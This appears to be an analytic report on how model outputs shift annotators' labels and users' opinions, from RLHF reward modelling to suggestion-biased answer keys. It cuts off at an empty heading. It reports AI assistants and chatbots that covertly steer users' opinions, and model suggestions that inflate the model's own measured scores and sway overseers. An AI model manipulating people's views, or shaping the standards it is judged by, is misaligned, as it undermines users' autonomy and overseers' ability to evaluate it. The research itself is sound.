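# How seeing language model outputs changes the preferences of annotators and users

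## What counts as a measured shift in preference?

Developers of large language models hire people to label texts, choose the better of two model-written answers, and check labels that a model has produced. These annotators often see a model's output while they judge, and so do users who write with an AI assistant or discuss a question with a chatbot. Experiments have found that people in this position often answer differently than they would have without the output. How much this difference reveals about what they want depends on how the researchers measured it.

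The experiments come from two settings. The first is paid annotation, where annotators (or "labelers") label texts or judge model answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave annotators excerpts from recorded community conversations, many of them about COVID-19 vaccination in New York, and asked which themes from a fixed list each excerpt touched on. Some annotators saw only the excerpt, while others also saw tags that a language model had suggested. The second setting is ordinary use. A user writes a post with software that offers to finish the sentences, or argues with a chatbot about a policy, and researchers test whether the user's own opinion has changed.

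In this report, exposure means seeing a model's label, suggestion, answer or argument before giving the judgment that researchers measure. A shift is the difference between the judgments people give after exposure and those that they, or comparable people, give without it. A preference is a ranking of options that a person holds or reports. Intent is broader and covers what a person wants a piece of work to achieve, including the standards they would judge it by.

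### How comparisons become a reward model

Annotators' preferences shape language models through a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its first-stage version. Comparisons are useful because, for qualities like tone or harmlessness, picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing the ideal one.

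The step from comparisons to scores usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that an annotator picks A. A one-point lead for A raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

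The formula treats each choice as a noisy report of a fixed quantity, which Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes as an underlying difference in quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, presents the formula only as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. If annotators choose A over B 75% of the time, the formula gives a gap of about 1.1 points. But the same 75% would result if half the annotators firmly preferred A and the other half had no view and flipped a coin.

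The formula also has no term for what the annotator saw beforehand. If two answers, A and B, are equally good, but 73% of annotators choose A because the screen shows a model's recommendation of it, training will score A one point above B. The reward model then treats the effect of the recommendation as a difference in quality.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind the annotation pipeline: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Most of the technical work has focused on pooling, but they argue, reasonably, that researchers should first check whether the responses are preferences at all.

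### Four study designs

The simplest design compares people who saw model output with people who did not. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set to argue for one side. Assignment was random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions, and a later difference too large to be chance comes from the assistant.

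This design cannot show which individuals changed their opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had the pro-social-media assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone. That difference could arise if ten people in every hundred switched to that view, or if thirty switched to it and twenty switched away. Asking everyone's opinion before the task would distinguish these cases, but Jakesch and colleagues decided against it because people who have just stated an opinion may feel bound to stick to it. They instead asked participants at the end what they had believed before the task. The assistant shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so asking people to remember their earlier view is a poor substitute for recording it beforehand.

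Measuring the same person before and after shows whose preferences changed, but it has its own problem. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9, spent five minutes with a chatbot, and rated the acts again. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4.

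Some of that shift would probably have happened without the chatbot. A rating of 8 is high partly because the person judges the act harshly and partly because of chance factors, such as a bad mood or a misread word, that usually don't recur. Extreme first ratings therefore tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This is called regression to the mean, and in this experiment it moves ratings in the same direction as the chatbot's persuasion. Teng and colleagues included control chats on neutral topics such as cats and dogs, after which the average rating remained 5.4. But that average pools high and low first ratings, whose regressions could cancel out. They also report further analyses that excluded regression to the mean. To separate the two effects, any such study needs to compare high first ratings followed by persuasion with equally high first ratings followed by small talk.

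Psychologists made a similar mistake for about fifty years when they took changes in ratings as proof that choosing changes what people like. In a standard experiment, people rated a set of items, chose between two that they had rated equally, and then rated everything again. The chosen item's rating went up and the rejected item's went down. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) simulated the experiment with participants whose true preferences never changed, adding random noise to every rating, and found the same pattern. Two items with equal noisy ratings usually differ a little in how much the person really likes them. The person tends to choose the one they like more, and the second ratings tend to reflect that existing difference.

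According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, Chen and Risen had already made this point with real people in 2010 by moving the choice to the end. Participants rated the items twice before choosing between two of them, and the ratings of those two still spread apart about as much as in the usual order, where the choice comes between the ratings. Choices may still change preferences, but the old design could not establish whether they do.

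Another approach is to record a person's first answer, show them the AI's answer, and let them revise their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Participants then saw an AI image classifier's answer and could change theirs. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer on 32.72% of trials. This design lets researchers observe each change right after the exposure.

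The weakness of this design is that participants who learn that the AI disagrees, and are then asked "would you like to change your answer?", may take the question as a hint. Responses that fit what participants think the researchers want are called demand effects, and they can occur in any of these designs. Jakesch and colleagues tried to limit them by not asking the key opinion question immediately after the writing task. They also asked participants what they thought the study was about, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions.

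In the remaining design, researchers measure preferences again after a delay, without the model present. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again, while a control group chatted about a non-political topic. The AI's effect was 12.9 points right after the conversation, and 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people five to ten months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments, found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month.

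Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. That seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted. The 11 points that vanished are more ambiguous, because they could reflect either a wish to please or a sincere change of mind that wore off.

### Text, answer and opinion

Studies in this area often conflate three outcomes that can differ: the text or label a person produces, the judgment they report, and the judgment they still hold later. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants wrote posts with an assistant whose suggested words they could accept by pressing the tab key, so someone in a hurry could let through a sentence they did not quite believe. The assistant moved the opinions expressed in the posts by about half a standard deviation, and the attitudes the same people reported in a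 survey afterward by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers did not survey participants again a month later, so neither result shows what they thought by then.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the labels that annotators chose. Each annotator worked under only one condition and did not label the same excerpts again without suggestions. The experiment therefore shows what a dataset looks like when annotators work with suggestions on the screen, which is what someone building a dataset needs to know. It does not show whether the annotators came to see the excerpts differently or just accepted tags that looked good enough.

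Glickman and Sharot counted revisions separately from people's first answers to new sets of faces, given before the AI's answer appeared. The AI was biased toward "more sad", and over the session participants' first answers shifted the same way, from 49.9% "more sad" in the baseline rounds to 56.3% during the interaction. A shift in first answers to new cases is better evidence that people's own way of judging has changed, because a revision may only be deference to the answer on the screen.

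### Subtracting the changes that would have happened anyway

People change their answers even when no model is involved. Ghafouri and colleagues found annotators who gave very different scores to the same exchange on different occasions. Any count of changes after exposure to model outputs therefore needs to be compared with how often answers change without it.

In a hypothetical study, annotators label a batch of texts as acceptable or harmful, see a model's labels, and label the texts again. This time 30% of their labels are different. A comparable group labels the same texts twice, with the same gap in between, but sees no model labels, and 18% of its labels change. Seeing the model's labels then accounts for at most about 12 points of extra change, some of which may be due to demand effects. A paper that reported the full 30% as the model's influence would overstate it by a factor of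 at least about 2.5. With 100 labels per group, treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0 to 24 points. With 1,000 labels per group, it is roughly 8 to 16 points.

The baseline matters even more when there are only two labels. If the model disagreed with an annotator's first label, any change the annotator makes will be to the model's label. On those items, an annotator who answers at random will look like one who is deferring to the model.

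Exposure can also prevent changes. In the face experiment, participants who had no partner changed their answers on 3.97% of trials, while those with an AI partner changed on only 0.3% of the trials where the AI agreed with them. The 12 points in the invented example are therefore a net figure. If the model's agreement prevented 5 changes per hundred labels, then exposure caused 17. Researchers can separate the two effects by counting changes separately for items on which the model agreed with the first answer and items on which it did not.

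### Four things a shift can be

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A on Monday, reads a model's critique of both answers on Tuesday, and now prefers B. The change could be random noise, if the two answers were so close that the annotator might well have picked B on Tuesday without the critique. It could be bias, if the critique swayed the annotator by sounding authoritative or by fixing their attention on the first fault it named. In that case, a mistaken critique would have been just as effective. It could also be an informed change, if the annotator learned from the critique that A cites a law that no longer exists, checked this, and would stand by the new judgment next week. Or the annotator may have had no real view on Monday about what a good answer would look like, picked A because the form required a choice, and formed a preference only while reading the critique. Psychologists have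 long argued that people form many of their preferences only when asked for them.

Asking annotators whether a change in their preferences was informed is not a reliable test, because they can sincerely say it was and be wrong. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

These causes of a shift call for different remedies. Averaging over more labels reduces noise but not bias, which is better addressed by collecting the judgment before showing the model's output. If a person changed their answer because the output informed them, the later answer is more trustworthy than the earlier one. If the preference first formed during the exposure, there is no earlier preference to return to.

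This matters for supervising AI systems because a supervisor generally has to look at the work to judge it. Schroeder and colleagues found that a model's measured performance rises sharply when the answer key comes from annotators who saw that model's suggestions. An overseer who approves a long report or a large piece of software after reading the system's own account of it is in a similar position to those annotators. Did the overseer already have an intent that a better procedure could have recorded in advance, or did the work help form the standard they used to judge it?

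## How much do judgments vary when no model suggestion is shown?

People who answer the same question twice often give different answers, even when nothing has happened in between to change their minds. The political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known case for this in a 1964 book chapter, "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics". He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's first answer poorly predicted the next one.

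If these people had really changed their minds, the changes should have accumulated, and answers given four years apart should have matched less well than answers given two years apart. On one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions and that the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers call these random answers, given by people who have no opinion on the question, non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotation form that requires a score from 1 to 100, with no option for "I have no view", encourages the same kind of answer.

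### Ratings that should have matched

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Neither team had planned a retest, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to search for near-repeats afterward.

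They used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 meaning that the lists match. They set the cutoff at 0.9 for PRISM and at 0.7 for PluriHarms, where no annotator saw the same prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the score differences within a person. Of the 683 PRISM pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of the 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

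Among the inconsistent PRISM pairs, 44 had the same prompt, the same answer and the same model. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
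| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A model's agreement with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues think the annotator's score depended on which of these came to mind. They think the same happened in PluriHarms, where an annotator gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

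They also argue that inconsistency affects the labels a developer would get. For each PluriHarms annotator, they measured how much the person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that scores within a theme varied about as much as scores chosen at random. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those with above-median ratios. They report that removing the high-ratio annotators flips the majority verdict between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of prompts.

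### Problems with the counts

The 19.9% is not a pure retest rate, because in 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs the person scored two different answers to the same or nearly the same prompt, and may have liked one more. Only the other 65 pairs involved the same answer text.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, and concludes that inconsistency is routine. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled rate of 19.9%. The 56.4% probably describes a larger pool of pairs. A robustness check in the appendix, using the same 0.9 cutoff, lists 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. A more complicated possibility is that both figures describe the 683 pairs and a few very consistent people contributed most of them, which would lower the pooled rate but barely affect the median.

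PRISM's design probably explains why one pool is 64 times the size of the other, though Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the difference. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each of its 8,011 conversations, which gives up to six pairs of answers per opening prompt and up to 48,066 pairs in total. If these make up most of the larger pool, its 54.9% mainly counts people who used the slider as intended, to give different scores to different models' answers, such as 80 for one and 40 for a worse one. That would also explain why the rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the cutoff for similar prompts is 0.6 or 1.

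Even the 44 exact repeats may not all be retests. After the opening turn, PRISM participants scored two answers from the same model together, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. One of the 44 is a reply to a user thanking the model for tips about investing. The same person is unlikely to have had this exact exchange in two separate conversations. Its two scores were 100 and 50. In four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, one of the scores is exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

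Kirk and colleagues had done their own check of cases where one person scored identical answers, usually because two related models had given the same reply to a prompt. They also happened to find 44 cases, but they kept the consistent ones. The median difference in score was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. Because participants mostly scored these copies together, the differences show how precisely people use a slider, but are little evidence of how stable their views are from one week to the next.

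Ghafouri and colleagues, by contrast, classified only cases with a difference of at least 15 points. The 57% is therefore a share of the large discrepancies, and the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes could be tiny. They acknowledge this limit. The lack of smaller differences for comparison matters most for greetings and other social formulas, which make up 18 of the 44 cases, all of which they classified as non-attitudes. That result follows almost directly from their rule, which treats large differences as non-attitudes when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference. It would be more informative to know how often people who score a greeting twice give it about the same score, because if nearly everyone does, the person who gave 10, 50 and 100 is unusual.

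The researchers did the sorting themselves and report no second coder for the 44 cases. For PluriHarms, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which of two prompts was worse. Other readers could easily disagree, for instance about whether a noncommittal reply gives someone grounds for a preference.

The PluriHarms figure has a more serious problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the headline figure, they count an annotator as inconsistent for rating the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, but in their appendix they count the same annotator as consistent. The appendix's percentages imply that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations are of this kind.

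The other three pairs are a fairer test, since the researchers thought both prompts in each pair asked for the same thing. The two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of observations, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. Some of this variation is not random. One reactor prompt averaged 79.6 and the other 64.7, so annotators as a group found the first wording more alarming. A pair about reverse-engineering software gives better evidence of noise in individual judgments. Its two averages were only 1.1 points apart, yet 22% of annotators gave the two prompts scores that differed by more than 30 points.

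### Are strict annotators more consistent?

The link between consistency and strictness could partly come from the scale. Someone whose scores average 95 out of 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the person's overall variation corrects for some of this. But an annotator who gives nearly everything in the dangerous themes 95 to 100, and a few harmless prompts close to 0, will still get a very low ratio, because their scores barely vary within a dangerous theme but vary a lot within random sets.

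The ratio can also make people look inconsistent because they distinguish between prompts on the same theme. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. Suppose an annotator scores five prompts about self-harm 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, and uses the same scores for every other theme. The scores vary as much within a theme as across themes, so the ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Another annotator who gives all five prompts 100 looks highly consistent and also has a higher average. The correlation Ghafouri and colleagues found could therefore arise because some people make fine distinctions while others condemn whole topics, even if nobody answers at random.

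The 18.6% figure needs a similar correction. To get it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 of the 150 labels flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together that is 28 labels, or 18.7%, so the published figure probably adds up both simulations. If so, removing the less consistent annotators flips 11.3% of labels rather than 18.6%. Some of those labels would flip with any change of annotators, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, for which a few points decide the label.

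### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the annotators' inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and which vary with wording and type of content. This rules out people who never read the prompts, but it is weaker evidence against brief lapses of attention, which are probably more common on dull content such as greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues also attribute the cases they call "measurement artifact" to confusion or careless reading.

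Another objection is that the standard formula for turning comparisons into scores can already handle this, with extra terms for how erratic each annotator is or how hard each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but they argue that a response with no preference behind it should be thrown out, while one that depends on the wording calls for a better question. Treating both as degrees of noise hides that difference. They seem right that the remedies differ. Their further argument, that ordinary noise models cannot correct for errors that lean toward permissive judgments, is weaker because it rests on the ratio.

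### People who judged the same item twice

A planned retest avoids most of these problems, but few researchers run one. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56, mostly about machine translation, that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Where the interval between the two rounds was known, annotators had usually repeated the items in the same session, when they might still remember their first answers.

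Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest, in which sixteen annotators labeled 50 items in each of four tasks and labeled them again two weeks later. They judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word referred to something mentioned elsewhere. Overall, annotators repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, close to the 74.5% found in an earlier study of hate-speech labels. Agreement between different annotators was 66.7%. Every individual's rate of repeating their own labels fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few bad workers don't explain the inconsistency. Abercrombie and colleagues had picked items on which previous annotators disagreed, so the rate for ordinary items is probably higher.

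It is tempting to read 74% as "three-quarters real opinion", but even a coin-flipper repeats a two-way label half the time. For offensive language, where the rate was 74.4%, Converse's picture would mean that annotators had a firm view on about 49% of items and guessed on the rest:

$$0.49 + 0.51 \times 0.5 \approx 0.74$$

A different picture fits equally well. Annotators might lean one way on every item and choose the label they lean toward 85% of the time. The chance of the same label on both occasions is then

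$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.74$$

A single retest cannot show whether every label reflects an opinion or only half of them do.

There is even less evidence on comparisons of model answers, the kind of judgment that RLHF mostly uses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study from October 2026, people compared two answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times for 51 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use in testing their reward model.

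With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some changes may have been to a tie rather than to the opposite preference.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger retest, this one on moral choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as life expectancy after the transplant, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to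 two weeks. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

These participants had passed every attention check, which supports Ghafouri and colleagues' conclusion about inattention. People who took longer to answer were also less stable, whereas careless clicking would have made the faster people less stable. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, whereas time made no difference in Converse's survey. Some participants had apparently changed how they decided, for instance by taking fewer features into account. An earlier and smaller study of kidney choices, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also found that models fitted to different sessions made different predictions.

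### The range to expect

The kidney figures aren't directly comparable with the others because they measure how often an answer differs from the person's majority choice, not from one earlier answer. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). For someone who departs from it 6% of the time, the two answers will differ about 11% of the time.

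| Judgment | Source | Time between judgments | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a word refers to something | Abercrombie and colleagues | Two weeks | 19.5% |
| Whether a text is offensive | Abercrombie and colleagues | Two weeks | 25.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Abercrombie and colleagues | Two weeks | 27.4% |
| Positive, negative or objective sentiment | Abercrombie and colleagues | Two weeks | 30.8% |
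| Better of two model answers, strong first preference | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Three days | 26.1% |
| Better of two model answers, slight first preference | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Three days | 41.4% |
| Which patient gets a kidney | Keswani and colleagues | Up to two weeks | Roughly 11% to 32% |

Judgments of easy items should rarely change, perhaps under 10% of the time. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two model answers were, and they gave identical answers the top score in 31 of 32 checks. Their ratings of ordinary pairs were also highly stable when they saw the same pairs again in reversed order. In PluriHarms, 89% of annotators rated two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives within 15 points of each other.

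When people label contested texts a second time a couple of weeks later, they can reasonably be expected to change 20% to 30% of their subjective labels. For choices between model answers, the range is 25% to 40%, though this estimate is very uncertain. For value-laden choices, it runs from about 10% when most considerations favor one side to about 30% when they conflict. The PluriHarms pairs suggest that nearly a third of people will move their rating by more than 15 points on a 100-point scale when the wording changes, though part of that is a response to the words themselves. An item's difficulty seems to matter more than whether it concerns values. Abercrombie and colleagues found no divide between offensive language and sentiment and the two more technical tasks, although they had expected one.

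In two studies reviewed by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators were less consistent with their earlier labels when they waited longer before labeling the same items again. One study varied the interval from a few minutes to a few days, and the other from a week to a month. If an annotator reconsiders a label seconds after seeing a model's suggestion, a two-week retest is the wrong baseline because it would make the model's influence look too small.

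Developers could collect such baselines cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to estimate the noise in a dataset but not to assess individual annotators, because someone whose true rate of self-agreement is 75% could easily score from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats.

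These rates matter more for studies that count how many individual answers changed than for studies that compare group averages, where random changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. If half of a group first calls a text offensive and a quarter of the people on each side then switch at random, half of the group still calls it offensive.

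## How far do labelers move toward labels a model suggests?

Crowdworkers who see a model's suggested labels accept most of them, including many they would not have chosen alone. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with 200 excerpts from the New York conversations. Community workers there had created 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who influenced a health decision and "Mistrust or Skepticism" for doubts about the vaccine. Five annotators read each excerpt and ticked every label that applied.

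Schroeder and colleagues compared a control group, which saw no suggestions, with four groups that did. Three of the four saw labels that GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, had chosen for the same excerpts. One saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags:", another saw them under the heading "Suggested tags from AI:", and the third saw the suggested boxes highlighted in advance. The fourth group saw plain-text suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers then ran a control group and a plain-text GPT-4 group on 200 excerpts from conversations about community problems in Boston, with a list of 41 labels.

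Schroeder and colleagues give different numbers of annotators in different versions of the paper, with 410 in the full text and 350 in the published abstract. The planned number was probably 350, since seven groups of 50 people with 20 excerpts each would make 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. The larger figure may include people who took over unfinished tasks, or the 35 who did a preliminary check of how well annotators agreed.

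To get one set of labels per excerpt, the researchers kept a label if at least three of the five annotators had ticked it. They also tried stricter rules of four and five votes. They then calculated what share of the model's suggested labels the crowd had also chosen:

| Votes needed | No suggestions (compared with GPT-4's labels) | GPT-4's labels shown | Llama's labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% | 65% |
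| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% | 30% |

Ordinary inconsistency cannot explain these gaps, because it affects the control group as much as the others. But majority voting may have magnified them. The figures for three, four and five votes imply that individual annotators ticked somewhere between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them, and between 65% and 78% when they could see them. The instructions may also have contributed to the gaps, because they allowed the assisted groups to use the suggestions.

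The suggestions did not save time. Annotators in the New York control group took 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, probably in part because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. But assisted annotators felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community better. They did no better or worse on a few easy test questions, which annotators across all groups failed 11.6% of the time.

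### How suggestions inflate a model's score

Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with an answer key made by people. A common measure of the match is F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are in the key, and recall, the share of the key's labels that the model found.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

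F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

Suggesting labels to annotators can change the model's measured score, as happened with the label "Basing decisions on data", which applies when a speaker mentions weighing data, research or evidence in deciding about the vaccine. The control group used it for 4 of the 200 excerpts, and the group that saw GPT-4's plain-text suggestions used it for 19. GPT-4's F1 on this label was .36 when scored against the control group's labels and .81 when scored against the assisted group's.

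These numbers fit together only if GPT-4 suggested the label for 18 excerpts. Schroeder and colleagues list 12 in an appendix, but the precision and recall they report there suggest that they swapped the two models' counts. With the control group's key, 4 of the 18 suggestions are correct, a precision of 22%. Those 4 are all the uses in the key, so recall is 100% and F1 is .36. With the assisted group's key, 15 of the same 18 suggestions are correct, a precision of 83%. That key has 19 uses, so recall is 79% and F1 is .81.

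The choice of labels would also change what research on the conversations concludes. A researcher using the control group's labels would conclude that evidence rarely figured in people's decisions, while with the assisted group's labels, evidence would tie with the wish to get back to normal for second place among personal motivations.

Averaged over all 20 labels, GPT-4's F1 was .47 when scored against the control group's labels and .79 when scored against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's F1 rose from .44 to .79 in the same comparison, using annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions. GPT-4's largest increase was on "Health Education & Support", from .20 to .76. Its score stayed at .81 on "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where it already matched the control group well.

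GPT-4's score of .47 against the unaided crowd's labels may be too low, because the model loses points whenever it labels an excerpt correctly and the crowd got it wrong. Its higher score against labels made with its suggestions may therefore not be all inflation. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where annotators saw no suggestions, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different models labeled alike, while crowdworkers agreed far less on those texts. An answer key made with GPT-4's help will contain some of GPT-4's own mistakes, so a fairer key would come from experts who had not seen the suggestions. The community workers in New York had labeled the conversations themselves, but Schroeder and colleagues used the crowd's majority vote as their key.

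Showing annotators the same suggestions also makes them agree with each other more. Researchers commonly treat agreement as a sign that the labels are reliable, but annotators can agree because they all accepted the same doubtful suggestion.

### Did each crowd follow its own model?

Comparing the crowd that saw GPT-4's labels with the crowd that saw Llama's could show more about the shift, but Schroeder and colleagues don't report this comparison. The two models' labels matched each other with an average F1 of .62, better than either model's matched the control group's, so the two crowds would have become more alike even if each had simply copied its own model. The comparison would therefore need to focus on excerpts that only one of the models gave a particular label.

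For the label "Employers", each crowd moved toward the model whose suggestions it saw, as can be roughly worked out from the published scores. The control group used the label for 8 excerpts. GPT-4 suggested it for 16 and Llama for 24 (after undoing the apparent swap), and 13 of these were the same excerpts. The crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions matched GPT-4 with an F1 of .91, and the crowd that saw Llama's matched Llama with an F1 of .96. With scores this high, the Llama crowd must have accepted nearly all of the 11 suggestions that Llama but not GPT-4 had made, and the GPT-4 crowd can have used the label for only two or three excerpts for which GPT-4 had not suggested it.

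By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 would have scored between about .58 and .71 on "Employers" if the answer key had come from the annotators who saw Llama's suggestions. It scored .50 with the control group's key and .91 with the key from annotators who saw its own suggestions. So at least .20 of its score on this label seems to come from annotators seeing GPT-4's suggestions rather than Llama's. The other 19 labels may be different. Schroeder and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could run the full comparison.

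If the two crowds had chosen the same labels even where their suggestions differed, that would have been a sign that annotators had their own standard and that the suggestions mainly prompted them to apply it more carefully. The pattern for "Employers" is harder to interpret, because annotators may have accepted any label that looked plausible, or each model may have suggested different labels that did fit and that annotators had overlooked.

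Annotators can easily overlook a label when they have 20 boxes to consider. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what a text reveals about its speaker. They missed that someone who complains "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is probably a vegetarian, but a model identified it. An annotator who adds a label after a reminder like this has made an informed change.

Some of the suggestions that annotators accepted in New York seem to have been poor, though. Schroeder and colleagues include a screenshot in which GPT-4 suggests "Employers" for a speaker who praises a place for its children's activities and for getting people jobs. The label is meant for workplaces that influenced someone's health decisions, but the speaker doesn't mention health. The GPT-4 crowd turned down at most one of the model's 16 "Employers" suggestions, so a majority probably accepted this one.

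Nobody labeled the same excerpt both with and without suggestions, so we can't tell whether these annotators changed their minds or never formed a view of their own.

### When the suggestion is wrong

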